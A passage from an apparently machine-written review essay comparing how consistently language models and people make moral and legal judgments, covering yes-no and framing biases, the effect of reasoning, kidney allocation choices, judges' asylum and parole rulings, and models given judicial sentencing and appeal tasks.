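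Luna's result changed much more. Its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the equivalent figures with numbers and signs fell to +0.07 and +0.13, none of them clearly different from zero. Its ordinary yes-no answers, which had shown almost no pull on the approve-or-oppose questions, now showed a pull of −0.29 towards "no". Luna therefore tends to say yes to one kind of question and "no" to another, and neither figure should be read as a general disposition. The same caution applies to every model in the study, since Huang found that the size of a pull depends on how the question is reversed.

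### The effect of reasoning

Huang ran the same models with and without reasoning and measured each pull separately, whereas most of the studies of reasoning in the previous section compared different models or counted all changes together. The table shows the results for five models that answered with the letters A and B. A positive number in the first two columns means a pull towards the affirmative verdict, and a negative number in the last two means a pull towards the letter "B".

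| Model | Verdict, no reasoning | Verdict, most reasoning | Letter, no reasoning | Letter, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.05 | −0.02 | −0.32 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.22 | +0.12 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | +0.42 | +0.23 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the large preferences for a letter, but only about halved the verdict pulls of GPT-5.4 mini and Luna. Perhaps a model that has worked out its decision no longer relies on an arbitrary label, while a tendency to go along with the question can affect the reasoning itself. This explanation is speculative, since Huang measured only the answers.

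In the July version, reasoning also reduced the pulls in ordinary yes-no answers. Haiku 4.5's pull towards the word "no" weakened from −0.53 to −0.27, and its pull towards the last option weakened from −0.33 to −0.12. But Nemotron-3-Nano, a small openly available model from NVIDIA, became more biased when it reasoned. GPT-5.4 mini's verdict pull rose to +0.32 at a low reasoning setting, then fell to +0.12 at the highest.

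A model may produce no reasoning even when reasoning is turned on. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 produced none in 99% of its answers, and Luna produced none in about 60%. An experimenter who compared "on" with "off" at that setting would mostly be comparing answers produced without reasoning in both conditions.

### Whether there is a stable stance underneath

If Sonnet 4.5 answers "no" to nearly everything, it might have no view about the dilemmas. To find out, Huang asked the models to rate each action, using two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100) and three wordings, such as how "acceptable" or how "right" the action was. The top of the scale meant complete approval in some versions and complete disapproval in others, and sometimes the model rated the alternative to the action instead. Each version ran in a fresh session.

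Huang converted all the ratings to a single scale from −1 to +1. After removing random variation between runs, the standard deviation of a model's ratings of the same dilemma across these versions was typically 0.10 to 0.21. The gap between a model's highest-rated and lowest-rated dilemmas was much larger, at least 1.35. The models therefore distinguished between the dilemmas in much the same way however Huang asked for a rating.

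The models also said in free text what they would do. Two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read about 23,000 of these answers and recorded which option each one chose. Both recorded a choice for 97.5% of the answers, and they always recorded the same one. For each tested model, Huang then compared these choices with the ratings across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The stance calculated from yes-no answers, *z*, matched the free-text choices equally well.

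Something fairly stable therefore seems to lie behind the unstable answers. Huang describes the relation between them with a formula in which *θ* is the model's stance according to its ratings:

*p*₊ = *σ*((*θ* + *m*)/*s*) and *p*₋ = *σ*((*θ* − *m*)/*s*)

Here *σ* is the logistic function, *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The *susceptibility*, *m*, is how far the form of the question shifts the answer, and is negative when the pull is towards "no". A small *s* means the model's answers switch sharply from rejecting to favouring as its stance crosses zero.

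Huang's estimates for the effect of position on Sonnet 4.6 are close to *m* = −0.13 and *s* = 0.15. With these values, a model with an exactly neutral stance favours the action 30% of the time under one version of the question and 70% under the other. A model with a stance of +0.6 favours it 96% and 99% of the time. The same susceptibility produces a large change when the stance is near neutral and almost none when it is strong. A low flip rate can therefore simply mean that the experimenter chose dilemmas on which the model's stance is strong.

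A large enough pull may override even a strong view. Sonnet 4.5's ratings ranged from −0.95 to +0.67 across the dilemmas, but with a pull of −0.91, the stances in its yes-no answers must have been within 0.09 of zero on average. Asking the same question again would not have helped, because the consistent replies made the answers look much more dependable than they were. In the July experiments, most models answered 82% to 92% of yes-no questions the same way every time Huang repeated them word for word. Yet between 15% and 50% of the dilemmas had two equivalent wordings that usually produced opposite answers.

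The formula did less well at predicting individual cases. Before looking at Haiku 4.5's yes-no answers to ten new dilemmas, Huang used the model's ratings to predict how strong its pulls would be. The predicted average pull towards "no" was −0.44, and the actual average was −0.49. But the formula was poor at predicting which dilemmas would have the largest pulls, with a correlation of only 0.20. It was also less accurate than simply assuming that the average effect of position would be the same as before.

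The evidence for a stable stance is good but limited, because Huang changed only the question and kept the text of each dilemma the same. It does not show whether the stance holds when the story is told differently, as in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's changes in point of view, or whether judging one case affects the next. The models may also have seen these published dilemmas, and people's answers to them, during training. That could help explain why their ratings resemble people's, though it would not make the ratings less stable.

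Stable ratings can also reflect very different views. On one dilemma, set in Rwanda, the average rating of the action was −0.67 and Gemini 3 Flash's was +0.99. Huang checked a sample of Gemini's answers and found that it had interpreted the scale correctly and consistently argued for the option with the better consequences. Nemotron's ratings were fairly steady mainly because nearly all of them were close to the midpoint, so consistency is a sign of a moral view only if the ratings also distinguish between cases.

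### What remains of the contrast with people

Cheung and colleagues were right that the models they tested were more sensitive than people to the form of a yes-no question. Huang's results do not make this harmless, because a user who asks only one question would be misled just as much by Sonnet 4.5's "no" whether it came from a bias toward the word or toward the verdict. Whether such a superficial failure counts less against a model's moral responsibility is a separate question. Users can easily reduce the bias by asking the model to choose between the two actions. In the July experiments, questions of that form brought it below 0.1 in every model.

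The contrast holds less well for language models in general. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and the two Gemini models had no pull larger than about 0.06, which is similar to the 4.6 points that Cheung and colleagues found in people. Because the two studies used different questions, we can't tell from these numbers whether people or models are more consistent, but language models do not inevitably have a large yes-no bias.

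The human side of the comparison is also less certain than it looks. Wording did shift people's choices in the original experiments, by an average of about 12 percentage points according to Huang's analysis of Cheung and colleagues' data, though not towards "no". Each person answered only one version of a dilemma, so nobody knows how many would have contradicted themselves.

Luna's yes-no answers looked unbiased until Huang used other labels, and the same could be true of people. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and that people filling in written questionnaires tend to favour the options listed first. Cheung and colleagues showed that people had no overall lean towards "no", but nobody has separated the effects of the word, the verdict and the position for people on these dilemmas. So far, the evidence supports a difference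 in overall bias between models and people, but it doesn't show that people are free of the separate biases that make it up.

The other difference that Cheung and colleagues found, the models' stronger omission bias, does not depend on any of this. Huang did not set out to test it, but the published ratings allow a rough check. In five dilemmas from Huang's main analysis, the option with the better consequences requires acting in one version and not acting in the other. In the assisted suicide and endowment dilemmas, all ten models rated that option higher when it required not acting, at every reasoning setting. In the other three, the differences went both ways. A preference for inaction can therefore appear without a yes-no question, but it seems to depend heavily on the dilemma.

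## Other experiments that give people and models the same cases

The yes-no bias made most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested look less consistent than people. Other experiments that compare people and models on the same cases have produced more varied results, with models changing their answers more than people did in some experiments and less in others. Changing less was not always better, because some edits to a case give a good judge a reason to change her mind.

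### Stressing consequences, suffering or closeness

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) wrote variations on about 300 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a criminal gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your family.

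Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models released between 2023 and 2025 each version of each dilemma 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. They calculated how often each model chose to break the moral rule at stake, such as "Do not kill". They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who each read only one version of any dilemma.

All three changes made people more willing to break the rule. The share who chose to break it rose by 8.3 percentage points when the text stressed consequences, 10.5 when it stressed suffering and 12.2 when it stressed closeness. Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 points, so the models were not much more changeable than people. But most models responded chiefly to consequences, which moved people least. On the 108 dilemmas that had all three variations, the models' average shifts were about 10 points for consequences,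 6 for suffering and 5 for closeness.

The contrast is less certain than these averages suggest. The margins of error for people overlap heavily (4 to 13 points for consequences and 5 to 19 for closeness), so the apparent order of the two could be due to chance. Sauter and Schirmer also told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family ties over calculating consequences.

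People's and models' answers also often shifted on different dilemmas. Across the 20 dilemmas, the correlation between GPT-5.1's shifts and people's was between 0.03 and 0.11, close to zero. Some of this mismatch must come from the small size of the survey. Only about 33 people read each version of a dilemma, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would have matched these figures poorly.

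People and models differed more clearly in a few cases. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people became moderately more willing to ban the user when the text stressed the harm this would prevent, while some models reversed their answer. In dilemmas that contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, people's answers shifted a lot, while the models' answers hardly changed. Sauter and Schirmer suspect this comes from training the models to follow instructions.

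None of these shifts is plainly an error. Killing the gang's leader is easier to justify if it would prevent further crimes as well as free the hostages. The screams show how badly the hostages are suffering, which matters morally, but a reader could have guessed that kidnapped people are terrified, and then the screams only make the suffering more vivid. Many people think that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, though a strict impartialist would say that it makes no difference whose family the gang has taken. A judge whose answers never changed might therefore be overlooking good reasons to change them.

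A researcher could find out how much of the shift is a response to reasons by adding irrelevant sentences of the same length. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include such a control. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits, such as a remark about the weather, changed verdicts about as rarely as repeating the question did. This suggests that extra text alone has little effect, though they used different models and cases.

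### When a small edit changes the meaning

A model can also be too stable. Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 published moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words, or even a single letter. For example, "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him".

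In one experiment, 374 people rated either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, the model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, were given both sets.

| Scenario | People, original | People, edited | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / shave him | −2.9 | +0.5 | −3.9 | −3.8 |
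| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 | −1.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.4 | +1.2 | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Setting traps for stray cats / rats | −2.8 | +1.2 | −4.0 | −1.6 |

On average, the edits moved people's ratings by 2.2 points and the models' by 0.4 (GPT-4o-mini) to 1.25 (Centaur). Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher for the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 for the edited ones.

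The models might have taken "shave" for a misprint, as a person correcting an essay would, although the instructions warned that surprising words were not errors. People gave an average rating of +1.8 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, so some of them had probably misread the sentence too, taking it to mean helping him across.

The published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, along with discussions of them or even people's ratings. A model could then reproduce the usual verdict without interpreting the sentence it was given. Schröder and colleagues give a more general explanation, that models treat new text like the training text it most resembles, even if the meaning is different. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, since an edited scenario resembles a published one in either case. Under both, close agreement with people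 on published material is poor evidence that a model would agree with them on new material. All the models in the experiment were from 2024 or earlier, or built on one that was, so current models may detect such edits more often.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and edited scenarios had a correlation of 0.99. In a test that only counted changes in ratings, it would have looked far more consistent than people. A useful test of consistency therefore needs some edits that should alter the verdict and some that should not.

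### Lives saved and lives lost

A model could also look more biased than it is if its training data included the test problem. Thousands of articles and textbooks describe Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and how people usually answer it, so a model trained on them could learn to give the same answers.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used a version of the problem and three less familiar ones, about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, one option was certain to save a third of what was at risk and the other was a gamble. The prompts described the outcomes as either gains or losses. All six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered without reasoning. They chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompts described losses.

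Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students, who could open up to four cards with more information before choosing. The gap was 19 points among decisions made after opening at most one card and about 11 points across all decisions. But the students read about the disease and the fund only as gains, and then about the storm and the wildfire only as losses. The gap could therefore reflect the topic or the order as well as the wording, and Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare its size with the models'.

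In other experiments on people, Tversky and Kahneman found a gap of 50 points, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found one of 47 points among philosophers. Both gaps are well within the range of the six models, so whether the models seem worse than people depends largely on which people and problems one compares them with.

The models could open cards too, and their gaps were nearly always smaller when they did. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from one version of the disease problem. With cards, these models chose the certain option only 73% and 66% of the time when that problem read "400 people will die for certain", compared with at least 96.7% in every other version of every problem. They may have been repeating a pattern from the textbooks, or the mention of deaths may itself have affected their choices, since none of the other problems threatened anyone's life. Chandramouli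 and Gernand tested neither explanation. The cards also mostly gave reasons against the gamble, so the smaller gaps do not show that more information made the models less sensitive to wording.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles for money. The order of the two gambles and whether they involved gains or losses strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1, but barely affected reasoning models such as GPT-5.1. People were much closer to the reasoning models. When Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same openly available models, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for most of the difference between the two kinds of model.

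This result is hard to extend to moral framing. A model good at mathematics can calculate the average payoff of a gamble for money, but no such calculation settles whether to kill a kidnapper. The formula that Ge and colleagues use to measure consistency also treats a chooser as consistent if their preference reverses between the gain and loss versions. That makes sense if money you might win becomes money you might lose, but then the facts have changed along with the wording. Under this formula, a person who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as people typically do in the disease problem, would count as consistent.

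### Decisive choices about kidneys

Some of the clearest differences between people and models are in how consistently they choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same decisions about kidney patients that people had made in earlier experiments. In one set of 14 decisions, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. Over 60 runs, the models went against their own usual choice from 0.2% of the time (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% of the time (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

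The human percentage measures disagreement between people, each of whom might have been certain, while a model's percentage measures disagreement between its own runs. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison because hospitals or patients would question one model repeatedly and get one view, whereas a group of people would give several. Boerstler and colleagues repeated controversial kidney decisions and found that individuals also sometimes change their answers.

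Dickerson and colleagues then let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option across most of the decisions, while the models hardly ever did. Offering "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" instead of the coin made little difference.

The models may have hesitated less because they often relied on a single feature. People generally preferred younger patients, but could favour an older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of other features. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Following such a rule leaves no reason to hesitate unless the patients are equal on that feature.

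Hesitation is not always a sign of careful weighing, though. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people may express indecision because they do not want to accept agency, which differs from finding the two claims equally strong. It is also difficult to train a model to flip a coin in the same cases as people do. After Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on the decisions of 132 people, the models started to flip coins. But over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen, and they chose in over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

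### Why a firm answer can be close to changing

A model that gives the same answer 60 times out of 60 seems to have a strong preference, but it may have a weak preference and a sharp threshold. Huang's formula for yes-no answers can illustrate this. Leaving out the effect of the question's form, the probability of choosing patient A is

*p* = *σ*(*θ*/*s*)

where *θ* is how strongly the chooser favours A over B, from −1 to +1, and *s* is how gradually the answers change as *θ* passes zero. Suppose that two choosers both favour A very slightly, with *θ* = 0.1, and that rewording the case moves both of them to −0.1.

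| | Gradual (*s* = 0.2) | Sharp (*s* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A before the rewording | 62% | 99.3% |
| Chooses A after the rewording | 38% | 0.7% |
| Disagreement between two answers to the identical question | 47% | 1.3% |

The gradual chooser looks unreliable and the sharp one almost perfectly reliable, but the same small push moves the first by 24 points and reverses the second nearly every time. Repeating the question measures only how sharp a chooser's threshold is. To find out how close the chooser is to that threshold, a researcher has to change the case, for example by making patient A a little older each time until the answer switches.

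Sauter and Schirmer found models that could fit this description. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely near 50% on the original dilemmas, but often reversed their answers when the text stressed suffering or consequences. Sauter and Schirmer take this as a sign that the new text was strong enough to overcome a firm preference. It could equally mean that the preference was weak and the threshold sharp. In that case, the models might also reverse their answers for trivial reasons.

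### Published dilemmas and other languages

Some comparisons do not measure instability. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 dilemmas that 1,675 Persian-English bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. Both models chose the best overall outcome in some dilemmas and kept to a moral rule in others, even though people often expect AI to be *utilitarian* and always choose the best outcome. This variation is desirable when the dilemmas differ in ways that matter. For example, in one dilemma you can move your dying son to a better hospital only by exposing nurses to a virus that would not kill them. In another, the nurses have medical conditions and could die.

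*A moral Turing test* compared 30 people with two versions of GPT-3.5. Both the people and the models were more willing to approve of sacrificing someone in impersonal cases such as Switch than in personal cases such as Push. The researchers call this a framing effect, but the difference between Switch and Push may matter morally. These dilemmas are also among the most widely discussed in philosophy, so the models could have learned the usual answers.

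Barabadi and colleagues studied bilinguals, and the language of a dilemma can affect people's choices. People tend to make more utilitarian choices when they read a dilemma in a foreign language, and the wording of the disease problem affects them less. A foreign language may carry less emotion, make readers slow down and think, or weaken the influence of norms they learned in their first language. But it can also make people less sensitive to social norms and lead to worse decisions, according to a 2026 overview listed among the University of Chicago's *All research*.

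A model's moral verdicts can depend on the language it is working in, even though it has no native language in the way a person does. English usually makes up most of its training text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports large differences between languages in the moral judgments of 13 openly available models. The values the models associated with a language seldom matched those researchers had measured among its speakers, so the models were not simply adopting the speakers' outlook. Their answers generally agreed best with human judgments in English, even when the human judgments came from Chinese sources. This looks different from the foreign-language effect in people, but the experiment did not ask bilinguals to judge the cases in both their languages.

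In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) tested people alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models' errors varied with the language, but not in the same way for every model. The tasks concerned logic and estimates of likelihood, so the results don't show whether a change of language affects moral judgments more in models or in people.

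| Effect | People | Models | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing consequences | 8 points more willing to break a moral rule | About 10 points | 22, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 |
| Stressing suffering or closeness | 11 and 12 points more willing | About 6 and 5 points | The same 22 |
| Small edits that change the meaning | Ratings moved by 2.2 points | 0.4 to 1.25 points | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Centaur |
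| Describing outcomes as losses, not gains | 11 to 19 points fewer certain choices among students, about 50 in older experiments | 27 to 79 points fewer | Six without reasoning, including GPT-4.1 |
| Departing from the usual choice of kidney patient | 17.3%, between people | 0.2% to 6.2%, between runs | Eight, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Changing the language | More utilitarian in a foreign language | Verdicts differ, with no clear human counterpart | 13 openly available models |

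## Judges and officials, and a model given a judge's task

Judges decide whether real people go free or stay in a country, and under the law they are supposed to treat like cases alike. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity, and the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for settling disputes. If a model is to advise or replace a judge, the inconsistency of actual judges is a better benchmark than that of volunteers answering trolley problems.

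### Asylum decisions and the previous case

In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) examined US asylum court records and found that judges were less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The difference was 3.3 percentage points where the effect was strongest, and Chen and colleagues estimate that case order alone reversed about 2% of decisions there.

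Differences in strength between neighbouring cases probably don't explain this result. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges generally heard them in the order they were filed. Chen and colleagues also adjusted for features of each case, such as whether the applicant had a lawyer, and for how often other judges in the same court were granting asylum at the time. Any remaining runs of strong or weak applications should have made neighbouring decisions more alike, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite.

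Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, as when someone expects tails after several heads. A judge who has just granted two applications may feel that a third would be too many. As evidence, they report that the effect was stronger after longer runs, and when successive cases were similar or close together in time. It was also stronger among less experienced judges and those who were neither very lenient nor very strict. They could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary application looks weak because it follows a compelling one.

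The effect runs in the opposite direction from the one in the trolley experiments, where people who condemned Push tended to condemn Switch afterward. It is also much smaller than the shifts of 10 to 20 points that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. The previous decision could influence a model only if the software put several applications into one conversation.

### Parole decisions and meal breaks

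*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported a far larger effect in Israel. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges, mostly on parole requests. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

Danziger and colleagues suggest that making repeated decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easier option of refusing. Favourable rulings did take longer, averaging 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2 for refusals, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. Parole board members seemed unaware of the pattern. Of the 16 asked, 15 said that the order of cases made no difference, and the other thought that later prisoners did better.

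The fall almost to zero comes partly from how the graph was drawn. Sessions varied in length, so the lowest points come from the small number of cases heard late in long sessions. When Danziger and colleagues left out the last fifth of cases in each session, the drop was about 45 percentage points.

Critics also doubted that the order of cases was arbitrary. Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions, said in Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* that the judges might have arranged their cases without the researchers realising. Danziger and colleagues argued in their paper that the order usually depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that prisoners heard soon after a break were more likely to have a lawyer, which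 could explain why they did better.

Andreas Glöckner (2016) raised the separate problem that judges may aim for sessions of a certain length. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a session lasts exactly an hour, and that each favourable ruling takes 7.4 minutes and each unfavourable one 5.2. Eleven unfavourable rulings take 57.2 minutes, which leaves 2.8. Replacing an unfavourable ruling with a favourable one adds 2.2 minutes, so eleven cases fit only if at most one ruling is favourable. Almost all rulings in eleventh place would therefore be unfavourable, even if the judge never tired.

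This explains the low figures late in a session better than the high ones at the start. Only 36% of all rulings were favourable, so if cases came in random order, about 36% of the first rulings should have been favourable, but 65% were. Judges might have taken breaks before cases they expected to be long, which would push favourable rulings to just after the break. But they would have needed to know more about the next case than Danziger and colleagues say they did.

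Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied newly collected decisions from the same setting, made between 2005 and 2008. They found a "similar, though weaker" pattern. It held both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without, and eleven other recorded characteristics did not vary with a prisoner's place in the session. They tested several predictions of Glöckner's explanation and found little support for it. But two of the four researchers had worked on the 2011 study, and nobody has yet confirmed the pattern in another country's parole hearings.

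Israeli prisoners heard later in a session did receive fewer favorable rulings, and the known differences between cases do not seem to explain this. The original figures probably overstate the difference. The cause is unknown, since Danziger and colleagues did not measure tiredness, hunger or mood, and the laboratory evidence that such factors affect moral judgment is weak.

Meier and colleagues estimate that raising a prisoner's chance of parole by one percentage point lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. If the order of cases was as arbitrary as they argue, some prisoners stayed in prison because of their place in the queue and were more likely to return after release.

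Only records of real decisions can show effects like these in experienced judges deciding high-stakes cases outside an experiment. But no judge in these records ruled on the same case twice, so researchers have to infer from many different cases how a single case would have been decided under other conditions. They can estimate that 2% of asylum decisions were reversed, but they can't identify any of the applicants affected. With a written vignette, an experimenter can change one detail and hold everything else fixed, but the participants' decisions don't affect a real defendant.

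### A war crimes appeal before judges, students and GPT-4o

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn tried to combine the control of a vignette with some of the realism of a court. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, a legally irrelevant difference. The researchers also varied whether a weak *precedent*, an earlier court decision on the same legal issue, supported the conviction or counted against it.

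The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. With only about sixteen judges per defendant, the margin of error is roughly 30 points either way, so the true effect of the defendant could be modest or very large. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

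The effect has not appeared in every experiment. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a lawsuit over a car accident and found no evidence that sympathy influenced them, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Sympathy may matter more when the defendant is accused of war crimes, or the first experiment may have overestimated its influence.

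*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) then gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, and the portrayal of the defendant did not. The judges had shown the reverse pattern. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) had tested 91 law students from elite universities on the same case, and their pattern matched GPT-4o's.

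The result is evidence that GPT-4o was more consistent than the judges in one respect, since the defendant's likeability did not affect its decisions. The question on appeal was a legal one, and a defendant's likeability does not change the answer. A judge who upholds the conviction of an unpleasant man and overturns that of a pleasant one, on the same law and conduct, has treated like cases differently.

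### Whether the model is too rigid

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. They tried to make it behave more like the human judges, for example by asking how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. Its responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, argues that experienced judges depart from strict rules because they know when a rule would produce an unjust result. On this account, students and GPT-4o would resemble each other because both lack that experience.

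This argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. A judge choosing a sentence may properly consider remorse or a hard childhood, and would miss relevant reasons by ignoring them. It is harder to see why sympathy for a defendant should decide whether a lower court got the law right. If the federal judges had thought it should, they could have said so in their reasons. Their silence suggests they were unaware of the influence or knew they could not defend it. Either would make sympathy a bias by Schwitzgebel and Cushman's test.

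The precedent gives critics a better argument. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately made it weak, so a good judge might reasonably have given it little weight. A model that follows a weak precedent as faithfully as a strong one is consistent, but it fails to respond to a difference that matters. The models that Schröder and colleagues tested had a similar fault when they rated shaving an elder as harshly as shaming him. An experiment that varied the strength of the precedent would show whether GPT-4o has this fault.

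Posner has since reported similar results from a dispute over which state's law applies. In an April 2026 lecture, described by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors, whereas AI models applied the governing rules without a mistake. The kind of law involved partly determines how impressive the models' performance is. A *rule*, such as a speed limit, usually settles the answer, but a *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves room for judgment, so two judges may apply it differently without either making an error.

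Posner also suggests that models behave this way because they learn law from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and leave out whatever else influenced the judge. On this view, GPT-4o decides cases the way judges say they do. Posner would still prefer to leave close calls to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### The order of the evidence

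A model that ignores sympathy can still be swayed by other irrelevant influences. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training had rated in an earlier experiment. Each case had a section of evidence pointing to guilt and another pointing to innocence. Everyone rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), and some also had to give a rating halfway through.

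Both versions contain the same evidence, so this is a framing effect as defined earlier. In probability theory, too, someone who updates correctly on two pieces of evidence reaches the same belief whichever comes first. The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the evidence of guilt came last.

| | Final rating only | With an earlier rating halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 points | 1.77 points |
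| GPT-4o | 1.23 points | 1.80 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 points | 0.60 points |

GPT-4o, which had ignored the defendant's character in the war crimes appeal, was at least as sensitive to the order of evidence as people were. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was much less sensitive. For both people and models, the order mattered more when they had to give a rating halfway through. This is a practical concern for any court that uses a model for preliminary assessments.

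Bessis and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect by changing the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the gap by about 0.3 points. Telling GPT-5.2 to be prepared to justify its judgment increased the gap by about 0.4 points. Addressing either model as a legal expert made no reliable difference. The models had to reply with only a number, so the experiment does not show whether writing out their reasoning would have helped.

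### Agreement on a sentence

Models also tend to vary less than judges when choosing sentences. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence that 123 retired judges had also considered. The models' sentences were less spread out than the judges' and closer on average to the judges' mean. As with the kidney decisions, the judges' spread reflects differences between judges, not one judge's inconsistency. A defendant has reason to care about both, since the sentence should not depend on which judge is available.

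The study also treats closeness to the judges' mean as a sign of accuracy, which is more doubtful. A program that gave every defendant in a case the average sentence would score perfectly on this measure, even if that sentence were too harsh for all of them. A model can be consistent and still biased. In a study of models as jurors in sexual assault cases, described in NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed less random variation than human jurors and required more evidence to convict, but they shared people's psychological biases.

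Models' sentencing recommendations can depend on plainly irrelevant facts, such as a defendant's sexual orientation. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 recommendations from six models and found that heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. Changing the prompt reduced the gap in some cases but did not remove it. Newer models will not necessarily do better on such tests. GPT-5.2 handled the order of evidence better than GPT-4o, but *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect on how fairly it judged.

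## Measuring human and model inconsistency on one scale

According to Wasson and colleagues, it "remains unsettled" whether order and wording affect models more than people. One reason is that experiments on people mostly report how far two groups' answers differ, while experiments on models mostly report how often one model contradicts itself. The experiments also differ in how much random variation they include, what the person or model can remember, how they have to answer, and how researchers chose the cases. Any of these differences can make people or models look more inconsistent than they are.

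### Converting one measure into another

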